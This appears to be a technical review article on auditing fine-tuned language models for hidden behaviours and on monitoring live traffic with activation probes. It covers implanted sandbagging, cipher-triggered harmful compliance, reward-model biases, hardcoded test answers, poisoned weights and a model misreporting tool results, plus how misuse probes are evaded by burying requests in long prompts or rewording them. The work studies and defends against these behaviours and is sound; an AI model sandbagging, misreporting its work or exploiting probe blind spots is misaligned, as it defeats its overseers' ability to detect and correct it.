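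A lead of six points is worth about three models out of 56. The tool in second place must have worked without access to the internals, since no earlier tool with access did better than 44%. An auditor who can't attach anything to the target would therefore have lost fairly little on this benchmark. Ten guesses is also a generous allowance, because in a real audit someone has to pick the right guess from among the wrong ones. (Sheshadri, Marks and Wang worked on both the benchmark and the adapter, but the agent and the scoring were the benchmark's standard ones.)

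The researchers also asked each model a fixed set of direct questions with the adapter attached. For 50 of the 56 models, at least one answer described the hidden behaviour correctly. This shows broad coverage, but one correct answer was enough for a model to count, however many of its other answers were false.

### Harmful compliance and reward-model biases

Another test used nine Llama models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in plain text. Screening the fine-tuning data might reveal nothing suspicious, because the data is either harmless or encrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed the adapted models' answers into five guesses per run. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and the method detected seven of the nine models at least once. The reports described the models as complying without refusing, but none mentioned a cipher.

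Shenoy and colleagues print one of the successful lists. Its first guess, that the model plays down medical emergencies, is a false description that the adapter often produces. The second guess, that the model complies uncritically, is correct. The fourth is that the model refuses harmful requests, though inconsistently, which hardly fits with the second. An auditor would need further tests to know which guess to believe.

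The researchers also tried the adapter on a Llama version of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 model organism, which has 52 reward-model biases. Across 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. They never mentioned the aim behind all the biases, which is to get high scores from reward models. The adapter was trained on model variants whose labels described what they do, so it presumably had little training in reporting why they do it.

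### What a claim of sandbagging is worth

The UK AI Security Institute had produced two sandbagging models, which deliberately underperform, for an auditing game in which ten detection methods all failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues tested an adapter on these two models. Its training had included sandbaggers, but it didn't describe the two models' behaviour correctly. It typically answered that the model gets questions about current events wrong unless the prompt includes a password, which is how the adapter's training examples worked.

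The researchers therefore counted any claim of deliberate underperformance. The two models made such claims in 33.0% of their answers, while AuditBench models, which have other hidden behaviours but don't sandbag, made them in 15.8%.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 fine-tuned models, of which 50 (5%) sandbag, and asks each model one question. About 16.5 of the sandbaggers and 150 of the other 950 will claim to sandbag. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model making the claim really sandbags is

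$$P = \frac{0.33 \times 0.05}{0.33 \times 0.05 + 0.158 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.0165}{0.1666} \approx 0.10$$

One such answer raises the probability from 5% to about 10%, so nine in ten of the flagged models would be innocent.

Asking the same model again adds less evidence than the first answer did, because all its answers come from the same weights and the same adapter. Whatever caused one false claim is likely to cause more. Each claim on its own multiplies the odds by about 2.1 (0.33 divided by 0.158), and ten claims would raise the probability to nearly 99% if they were independent. Shenoy and colleagues suggest one possible cause of false claims. The institute's models might share an incidental feature, such as their response style, with the sandbaggers in the training set, and the adapter might have learned to associate that feature with sandbagging.

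Asking a model 100 questions is still useful, because it shows how often that model makes the claim. The auditor then needs to know how much this rate varies among innocent models. Suppose the innocent models' rates follow a bell curve centred on 15.8%, and half of the sandbaggers exceed 33%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, about 40 of the 950 innocent models will also exceed 33%, so only 25 of about 65 flagged models are sandbaggers. If the standard deviation is 5 points, almost no innocent model will exceed 33%, and nearly every flagged model is a sandbagger. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that a broader comparison might show more variation, and they had no harmless Llama models as a control. The 33.0% figure comes from only two models.

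### Older behaviours, larger models and memorization

An auditor may also want to find behaviour that was in the model before anyone trained an adapter for it. To test this, the researchers took two AuditBench models, one that gives Anthropic's researchers uniformly positive feedback and one that hardcodes the answers to test cases. They used each as the base model for a new set of variants and a new adapter, and the adapter's training labels never mentioned the AuditBench behaviour. The adapters revealed the behaviour in 8% and 10% of the base models' answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, none of the models' answers revealed it.

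Bersia and Gaintseva's activation oracles similarly tended to leave out a secret that was present throughout their training. The drop here is smaller than one might have feared, but an auditor should still expect to miss more of a model's older behaviours than of its recent ones.

Larger models gave better reports. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct answers about new behaviours from the training categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. These figures probably overstate how well an adapter would do in an audit, because the researchers tailored the questions to the type of behaviour. They sometimes asked about heuristics, for example, which revealed what sort of answer to give.

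More varied training helped mainly with the kinds of behaviour covered in training. Increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised Qwen3-14B's score on new behaviours in those categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. Its AuditBench score rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

Memorization is part of the problem. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, trained an adapter on 520 variants of Qwen3-14B and found that its training loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps. By then it had seen each variant about 18 times, and its AuditBench score was starting to slip. Their remedy creates new training models by averaging the weights of two variants:

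$$\tilde{\theta} = \lambda\theta_i + (1 - \lambda)\theta_j$$

$\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The averaged model keeps something of both behaviours, and a language model combines the descriptions of the two behaviours into one label. Averaging requires no further fine-tuning of variants. It raised the rate of correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to 20%. The gain was only 0.36 percentage points on the hardest group of models, those that learned from synthetic documents and had the stronger training against confessing. Averaging can't produce a behaviour that none of the original variants had.

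### Whether this is introspection

An introspection adapter is a LoRA attached to the fine-tuned model, so its reports come from the adapted model. The deployed model might output a denial in response to the same question.

Shenoy and colleagues claim in their conference abstract that the adapter "induces faithful introspection", but in the full paper they don't claim that it necessarily achieves introspection in the sense proposed by Binder and colleagues. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* summarizes that sense as accurately answering questions about oneself when nothing in training would directly indicate the answer. It adds that a model could do this in ways quite unlike what we normally call introspection.

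The labels are another reason for caution. Some variants, especially those with rare quirks, never showed their implanted behaviour in the researchers' tests, but the adapter was still trained to report it. An adapter trained this way reports what the fine-tuning tried to teach, which usually, but not necessarily, matches what the model does. Leaving out the rare-quirk variants that never showed their behaviour made no clear difference to the results.

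*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) gives a stricter, testable definition. A report must be both accurate and grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose products on behalf of fictional characters, each with five random preference weights, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about a washing machine's noise. The training data never stated the weights, and common sense couldn't predict them because they were random. The researchers then prompted the model to state the weights and compared its answers with its choices.

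The model learned to act on the intended preferences before it could describe its behaviour accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched those preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights hardly matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

To test grounding, the researchers used small LoRAs trained on one character each. They estimated how much each part of a LoRA contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones. The reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. The choices also depended most on layer 38 in models with accurate reports, but on layer 49 in the others.

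This is promising because the test doesn't require anyone to understand the report. However, all 32 accurate models shared one partly trained starting point and all 32 inaccurate ones shared another, so the difference could partly reflect the starting points. Applying the same test to the AuditBench models would show whether an introspection adapter's reports are grounded, since a LoRA produces the behaviour there too.

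### A confessing persona

A language model can write as many different characters, and one critique of introspection adapters is that they bring out a character who tends to confess. Such a character would confess whether or not there was anything to confess, so its confessions would be true only by coincidence.

The results with very small adapters support this. On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single constant vector added at layer 20, which made correct reports about 2.4 times as common as with no adapter. A constant vector can't contain information about a particular variant, so it must change how the model answers. A rank-1 LoRA at one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. The researchers suggest that the adapter puts the model into an "introspection mode", which is close to saying that it selects a persona.

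The persona also seems to depend on the training set. When the training set included benign roleplay, Llama's rate of correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the roleplay biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour.

In informal experiments with the released Llama adapter, steering the model towards the role of a spy without using any adapter matched the adapter's detection rate in a small sample. In some of these detections, the model may have been displaying its quirk without reporting it. For example, a model trained to structure every explanation as a circular journey described its conversations as journeys that return to their starting point, but it might use those words about anything. In the same experiments, moving the model towards or away from its usual assistant character didn't improve its reports, which counts against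 the simplest version of the persona theory.

The persona alone can't explain why different variants give different correct answers. The 50 successes on AuditBench are weak evidence on this point, since a character who confesses to many common faults of chatbots would sooner or later mention flattery. Odd quirks are better evidence. One variant adds a caution label to every sentence, listing hazards and protective gear, and no stock confession would include that. For this variant of Qwen3-14B, the logit lens showed words related to the quirk at intermediate layers even without the adapter, but they faded before the output. With a small adapter attached, they persisted to the final layer. (This is a single example, and the words might have been there because the model was about to write a caution label.)

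I think the two explanations are compatible. The adapter may select a character who is willing to talk, while the implanted weights supply what that character says. An auditor needs to know how much of a report comes from each.

To measure this, a researcher could attach the same adapter to many variants, including controls fine-tuned on ordinary data, and ask them all the same questions. For each behaviour, the researcher would compare how often the variant that has it reports it with how often the other variants do. If the rates are about the same, the reports come from the persona. The sandbagging test made this comparison on a small scale, and the rate of true reports was only about twice the rate of false ones. Repeating the experiment with a persona vector in place of the adapter, at a strength that produces the same overall number of confessions, would show whether the adapter adds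 any accuracy. Finally, the researcher would remove the part of $\Delta_i$ that produces the behaviour and check whether the report disappears too.

### Reading the weight difference itself

With an introspection adapter, auditors run the fine-tuned model and have it answer questions about its own behaviour. Other methods take the change that fine-tuning made to the weights as input. If the developer fine-tuned the model with a LoRA, that change is the LoRA.

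*LoRAcles* introduces language models that take a LoRA's weights as input and answer questions about them. Boëlle and colleagues break the weight change down into its main directions and inject these into the reading model's residual stream. Training data is easy to make because they can fine-tune LoRAs on small sets of documents and train the reading model to answer questions about those documents. *LoRAcles* claims the best results on AuditBench and reports that the reading model can describe some behaviours of models fine-tuned without a LoRA.

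*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) compares reading a LoRA's weights with running it. The LoRAs replace skill documents, which are written instructions for handling a type of task, and each method had to reconstruct the document that a LoRA replaced. One method trained a reader to convert the weights directly into text. It recovered 22.7% of the key instructions when given the right LoRA and 22.5% when given the wrong one, so it had learned what skill documents generally contain and made almost no use of the weights.

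Running the LoRA worked much better. A writer LoRA trained on top of the adapted model, much as in an introspection adapter, recovered 39% to 44% of the instructions. With the wrong LoRA, it recovered only 1.3% to 1.5%. But the strongest results came from LoRAs that had stored the document's text in training. When a LoRA had learned only to behave as the document instructs, the same writers recovered 1% to 2%. This second case is closer to an auditor's situation, although a sentence about the behaviour would be enough for an auditor.

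For those harder cases, Swadha and colleagues used an agent that runs the original and adapted models side by side and looks for differences in behaviour. Two of the LoRAs had learned an arbitrary habit in a text-based household game, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. But when a LoRA had simply learned to play well, the agent's instructions helped almost as much if it had studied an unrelated LoRA (52% of games won, compared with 58%). A capable agent can guess how to play well, so only behaviour it couldn't guess tests whether it has learned anything from the model. Introspection adapters are likewise better tested on an arbitrary behaviour, such as adding a caution label to every sentence, than on a guessable one like flattering users.

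Auditors can even look for problems without running the model. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the weights of small language models as plain text and had to find the one that someone had poisoned. It succeeded in all 10 runs when the model was poisoned during its original training, but in only 7 when it was poisoned during later fine-tuning, which leaves the weights closer to those of the clean model. Length is also an obstacle, because even a rank-16 LoRA for Qwen3-8B contains 43.6 million numbers, far more than a language model can currently read in one prompt.

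## Probes that watch live traffic: the case of Gemini

An auditor can spend hours questioning one fine-tuned model, but an operator who wants to check every conversation needs a method that adds almost no compute. Probes add little because they use activations the model already computes. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), copying one layer's activations out of a running 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay for a single input and slowed a batch of eight by 0.067%.

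Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones. A student who asks how attackers broke into Equifax in 2017 uses much the same words as someone planning a break-in, and both can resemble ordinary programming questions.

The team trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short single prompts. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and programmers paste in whole code repositories. When the researchers placed harmful requests in prompts of that length, a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.13% of them, compared with 13.69% of short attacks.

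### From a million scores to one decision

Suppose a probe gives every token of a harmful request a score of 5 and every ordinary token a score of −1, and flags a prompt if the mean score is above 0. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 100 ordinary ones has a mean of 2, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens are part of a 900,000-token prompt, the mean is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt, so the probe doesn't flag it.

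An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. A small neural network first turns the activation at token $j$ into a vector $y_j$. The probe then computes

$$f = \frac{\sum_j a_j s_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = e^{q \cdot y_j}, \quad s_j = v \cdot y_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the token's score and $a_j$ is its weight, and training adjusts both $q$ and $v$. The full probe adds up several such terms, each with its own $q$ and $v$. Suppose each harmful token gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the short prompt, harmful tokens have 99.75% of the total weight, and the result is 4.99. In the long prompt, they have 4.3%, and the result is −0.74, so the probe misses the attack. Training on short prompts does not push the weights to the extremes that long prompts require. In the tests, the attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks.

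Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, because the harmful tokens score 5 however much code surrounds them. But a long prompt has many more ordinary tokens that could score high by accident. If each ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 200 tokens has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. One of the probes that used the maximum score caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

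The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes the weighted average within each window, and takes the highest of these averages:

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

With equal weights, a stray token scoring 5 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.4, which is below the threshold. Ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 5 give an average of 5, regardless of the length of the prompt.

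### Test sets and error rates

The four harmless test sets contained ordinary coding prompts, legitimate security questions, conversations about security that never turn harmful, and long prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The attacks included short prompts, long prompts with a harmful request among the code, and conversations that become harmful over several turns. The researchers deliberately made the test sets different from the data used to train the probes and set their thresholds. For example, they set the thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding.

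| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
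| Rolling window (the selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

The weighted error averages the error rates on all the test sets, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions, so it is not the chance of a wrong decision about a prompt.

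Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at a version of the maximum without being given that idea. The comparison slightly favours AlphaEvolve's design, because the search used some long prompts to choose between candidates.

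Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error in Kramár and colleagues' results, although they write at one point that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. Elsewhere they call the best probes comparable to Flash, which is fairer given the wide error bars. Some test sets also seem small. All the false-alarm rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are multiples of 1/61, so the selected probe's 11.48% is probably 7 out of 61 conversations.

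The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, while Flash missed 13.51%. People can also defeat probes by rewording attacks to disguise them, and this probe missed 42.46% of attacks disguised this way.

### Ninety true flags and a thousand false ones

Error rates that look low on a test set can still overwhelm an operator, because most live traffic is harmless. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A probe that catches 90% of harmful conversations will flag 90 of the 100. If it also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other 999,900, it will flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

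$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8.3\%$$

AlphaEvolve's design came close to these rates on short prompts. At the selected probe's rates, the operator would get 91 true flags and about 7,000 false ones. In earlier experiments, the researchers weighted missed attacks at 1 instead of 5. A probe of the same design then flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts but missed 16.71% of short attacks. At those rates, the operator would get about 83 true flags and 2,100 false ones, so stricter settings alone don't solve the problem.

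A second stage helps much more. Suppose a language-model classifier reads the 1,090 flagged conversations and correctly identifies 90% of the harmful ones, leaving 81 true flags. It will also wrongly flag some of the 1,000 harmless ones. The probe scored these as most like attacks, so Flash's 14.09% false-alarm rate on legitimate security questions is a more realistic estimate than its 0.3% rate on ordinary short prompts. At 0.3%, only 3 false flags would remain. At 14.09%, about 140 remain, and 37% of all flags are correct.

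That is still more than four times the share for the probe alone, and the language model had to read only about 0.1% of the traffic. But the system now catches 81 attacks instead of 90. The operator can recover some of the missed attacks by lowering the probe's threshold, since a false alarm from the probe now leads only to one more call to the language model.

The operator also has to verify the false-alarm rate. If a probe flags none of $n$ harmless examples, the true rate could still be as high as the $r$ for which $(1-r)^n = 0.05$, at 95% confidence. Getting $r$ down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* used this kind of bound to set thresholds for probes on language-model agents. One dataset had only 23 harmless cases, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 12%, so the method set no threshold when the rate was limited to 10%. On AgentDojo, a set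 of tasks for agents, 100 cases were enough to set one, but the actual false-alarm rate was 18.7%. Such a bound can fail by chance, and it assumes that new traffic resembles the cases used to set the threshold.

### What Google deployed

Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage system with two thresholds for the probe's score. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and treats those above the upper one as attacks, while Gemini classifies the rest. With Flash as the second stage, this system had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The improvement is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the researchers compared threshold settings on the test data.

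The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. The two-stage system is also much cheaper than running Flash on every prompt, though the exact saving is unclear. The paper puts its cost at roughly 1/50 of running Flash on everything, and says in one place that 8% of prompts are passed to Flash and in another that about 3% are. If all prompts were equally long, passing on 8% would cost about 1/12 as much as running Flash on everything, so the 1/50 figure may refer to a different setting or reflect shorter prompts at the second stage.

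Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed the successful deployment" of probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. That wording does not specify which design and thresholds Google uses. The published error rates come from test sets, so they only roughly indicate how many attacks the deployed probes catch. Anthropic appears to use a similar arrangement for Claude Opus 5. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that a probe screens all of the model's traffic for cyber misuse and passes flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier.

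### Probes for high-stakes conversations

A probe can also target a much broader category than cyberattacks. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations that might lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice, even if the user has no bad intentions.

All the training examples were synthetic. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on telltale words. They therefore had it invent situations first, then write messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". One remaining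 low-stakes message is a furious complaint about friends who can't decide where to have dinner.

They tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical records, conversations about mental health and tasks involving tools. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, which shows that probes trained on synthetic data can work on quite different text. However, GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned its criteria for high stakes. The researchers checked samples by hand and found substantial agreement with its labels.

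Here the attention probe and the plain mean did better than the maximum. A conversation about a patient or an investment can be high-stakes because of its content as a whole, while a cyberattack request may be one sentence in a million tokens of code. The right way to combine scores therefore depends on the category, and an operator would need to test Google's choice before adopting it. Single words still caused errors in the best probe. It rated a question about leaving through emergency exit doors with a food delivery as high-stakes, but changed its rating when the researchers deleted "emergency".

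A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee good results at the low false-alarm rates that live traffic requires. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. Because that rate still means 10,000 false alarms per million low-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

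They recommend the probe as the first stage, since it takes about a millionth of the compute of the language-model monitors. Their system ranks conversations by probe score, sends those nearest the median to a language model, and averages the two scores. The combination was more accurate than the probe or the language model alone for every language model except the strongest.

Choosing the cases near the median score suits their test sets, where half the conversations were high-stakes and the uncertain ones were therefore near the middle. It would work badly in the earlier example, with one harmful conversation in 10,000, because almost all the conversations near the median would be plainly harmless and the suspicious ones, with the highest scores, would never reach the second stage. When targets are rare, it would work better to use score thresholds, as Kramár and colleagues do, or to pass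 on the conversations with the highest scores.

Adding 32 labelled examples of the kind of text the probe would be used on noticeably improved its accuracy. With enough such examples, the probe surpassed even the best prompted language model. The number of examples a probe needs depends on what it detects. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), reducing the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for a high-stakes probe, but by up to 0.21 for a probe that detects whether the assistant followed the user's instructions.

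### A compliance probe that ignores the rule

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, examined probes that check whether a case violates a written rule, such as a requirement to delete personal data within 90 days. Their own probe needs no training by trial and error. They take a few texts that follow the rules and a few that break them, average the activations of each group, and use the direction between the two averages:

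$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}}{\lVert \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-} \rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = x \cdot d$$

Suppose the compliant average is $\bar{x}_{+} = (2, 1)$ and the violating average is $\bar{x}_{-} = (-1, -3)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, so $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the two averages score 2 and −3. A new activation $(1, -2)$ scores −1, which is below the midpoint of −0.5, so the probe classifies it as a violation.

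On a benchmark covering 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, this probe had an AUROC of 0.952. When the researchers deleted the rule from every text and refitted the probe, the AUROC was 0.955. Replacing the rule with one from a completely different area made no difference either. With only the rule left in the text, the AUROC fell to 0.563. The probe evidently detects whether a case sounds like a violation, regardless of the rule.

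Even the 0.952 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the layer that worked best on validation data, and a random direction chosen the same way scored 0.714 rather than 0.5.

They then built a test that a probe can't pass by detecting text that sounds like a violation. One rule allows simplified checks on dormant retail bank accounts below $1,000 and on institutional accounts below $5,000, and a second rule swaps the two limits. Simplified checks on an institutional account holding $2,500 comply with the first rule and violate the second, while the same checks on a retail account with that balance do the opposite. On 200 sets of this kind, the original probe's AUROC was close to chance, between 0.50 and 0.54 depending on the model. Refitting a more complex probe on these cases raised the AUROC to 0.67 at best.

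A language model that had to give its verdict in one token also failed, scoring 0.507. The same model scored 0.849 on a smaller sample when it could reason step by step. This is a good argument for a second stage that reasons before it decides, especially when the answer depends on comparing a case with a particular rule.

The Gemini probes may have a similar weakness, although they aren't given a rule to apply. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of legitimate security questions but only 0.7% of ordinary prompts, which suggests that it responds partly to the subject of security and not just to harmful intent.

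Sadhu and colleagues also tested their probe outside its training domain. They used eleven datasets on compliance and safety, fitted the direction on ten, and tested it on the remaining one. The average AUROC was 0.728, the same as for a classifier that only counts words. Fitting only on compliance data and testing on safety data gave an AUROC of 0.55, and the reverse gave 0.48. Thresholds carried over from other domains transferred even less well, with false-alarm rates of 77% to 94%.

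The probe also flagged 18.2% of everyday harmless prompts, which would mean about 182,000 false flags in a million conversations. Google's best probes do far better, probably in part because their training data included more than a thousand ordinary prompts.

### Refitting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a probe fitted to the original model may not suit the fine-tuned one. Refitting takes very little data. Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe with ten labelled pairs for fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, including models adapted for medicine, code and finance. The AUROC stayed within 0.007 of its value on the original model. The choice of pairs also mattered little, with a standard deviation of 0.014 between random choices.

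However, the ten pairs determine only the direction. The researchers used more labelled examples to choose the layer and the threshold, and an operator who wants to guarantee a low false-alarm rate still needs thousands of harmless examples. The experiment doesn't show how well the old probes would have worked without refitting.

Some changes to a deployment may not require refitting probes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that probes on prompts still work when the operator changes the batch size or numerical precision. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) converts the activations of several models into a shared format. One probe trained in that format worked almost as well as probes trained separately for each model, including on a model added later. Each new model still needs its own adapters.

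### Monitoring a known category and auditing for an unknown fault

To monitor live traffic, an operator chooses a category in advance, collects labelled examples and measures how often the probe is wrong. An auditor looking for an unknown fault can't do this, because there are no examples of it to label yet. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to monitor is difficult and warn of blind spots where nobody thought of a relevant category. If no probe raises an alarm, the auditor has evidence only about the categories the probes were trained to detect.

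The probes for Gemini also classify what users ask for, not what the model does. If a deployed model gave dangerous medical advice to only some users, a cyberattack probe would be unlikely to flag those conversations. A high-stakes probe might flag them, but it would also flag conversations with good medical advice.

Probes become more useful once an auditor has found a fault by other means. For example, after Anthropic's investigators discovered that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of its tools, they could have labelled some of those cases, trained a probe on them, and searched many conversations for more. If one conversation in 10,000 contained the fault, most of the flags would probably be false, but reading about a thousand flagged conversations is much easier than reading a million.

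## Probes for false and deceptive answers

Probes can also classify the model's own answers, which is closer to what an investigator needs when a deployed model has given someone a false answer. Some predict errors, such as a wrong date. Others aim to detect deception, where the model states something false while representing the truth internally.

### Predicting an error before the answer begins

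Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven open models 500 trivia questions and trained linear probes to predict which answers would be wrong. They recorded activations after the model had read the question but before it wrote anything, and again at the next four positions. For comparison, they computed the model's confidence in its answer from the probabilities it gave to the tokens it wrote. The table shows AUROCs.

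| Model | Parameters | Probe before the answer | Probe at its best position | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.658 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0.630 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

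From 410 million parameters up, confidence beat the probe at every size, even with the probe at its best layer and position. (Roy and colleagues put the largest gap at 0.157 in their text, but the AUROCs in their table give 0.101.)

Confidence can be computed only after the model has started to answer. A probe that works earlier could make the model decline the question or search for the answer first. But the early signal is weak, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.66 in the five larger models. Roy and colleagues report that the signal was significantly stronger before the answer than four positions later in two models, Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.012) and Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.038). Contrary to their report, the Pythia-1.4B result does not survive a Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing seven models, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

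A probe at this point may also be detecting how obscure the question is. Comparing it with a classifier given only the question's text would show how much the activations add.

### Why the probe's direction didn't repair the answers

Roy and colleagues then tried to correct the wrong answers. They took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, $v = \bar{h}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{h}_{\text{right}}$, and added a multiple of it to the activation just before the answer:

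$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Intervening both ways along the direction, at six strengths, corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models. The paper suggests that the direction may only correlate with errors, or that an intervention at one layer and one position may be too crude.

Another, more general reason to expect steering to fail on factual questions is that it adds the same vector whatever the question, but each question has a different right answer. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first reflects whether the model recognises the subject, and the second determines which answer it gives. Activations for right answers average $(1, 0)$ and those for wrong ones $(-1, 0)$, so $v = (-2, 0)$. If a wrong answer has the activation $(-1, 3)$, steering with $\alpha = -1$ moves it to $(1, 3)$, and the probe now predicts a right answer. But the second entry is still 3, so the model gives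 the same wrong answer.

Steering of this kind can help only if the model already contains the right answer but something prevents it from outputting that answer. That may be why Inference-Time Intervention, an earlier method for steering models towards truthful answers, targeted TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. Anthropic's "reward to penalty" edit likewise changed a choice without having to supply a missing fact.

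A correction rate of exactly zero is still surprising. Roy and colleagues report that it stayed at zero even when the models chose their words partly at random, which usually lets a model get a few more questions right by luck. They don't report how many answers the steering changed, so the result is weaker evidence against steering than it seems.

### Invented names, dates and citations

A long answer can contain dozens of true and false details, so one score for the whole answer isn't much use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have a clear beginning and end.

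The researchers prompted models for long, detailed answers about subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet marked the entities in each answer and searched the web for them. The researchers treated an entity as invented if the search contradicted it or found too little evidence for it. These labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude found 80.6% of them but flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

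Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the final "02". The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

BCE is a penalty that grows as a predicted probability $p$ moves away from its label $y$. The first sum covers single tokens, with a larger weight $w_i$ for those inside entities. The second sum covers whole entities $s$ and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later focuses on the most informative ones.

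The researchers also trained a version with a LoRA in the layers below the probe. The table compares the AUROC of both versions with that of two measures of the model's uncertainty about its next token.

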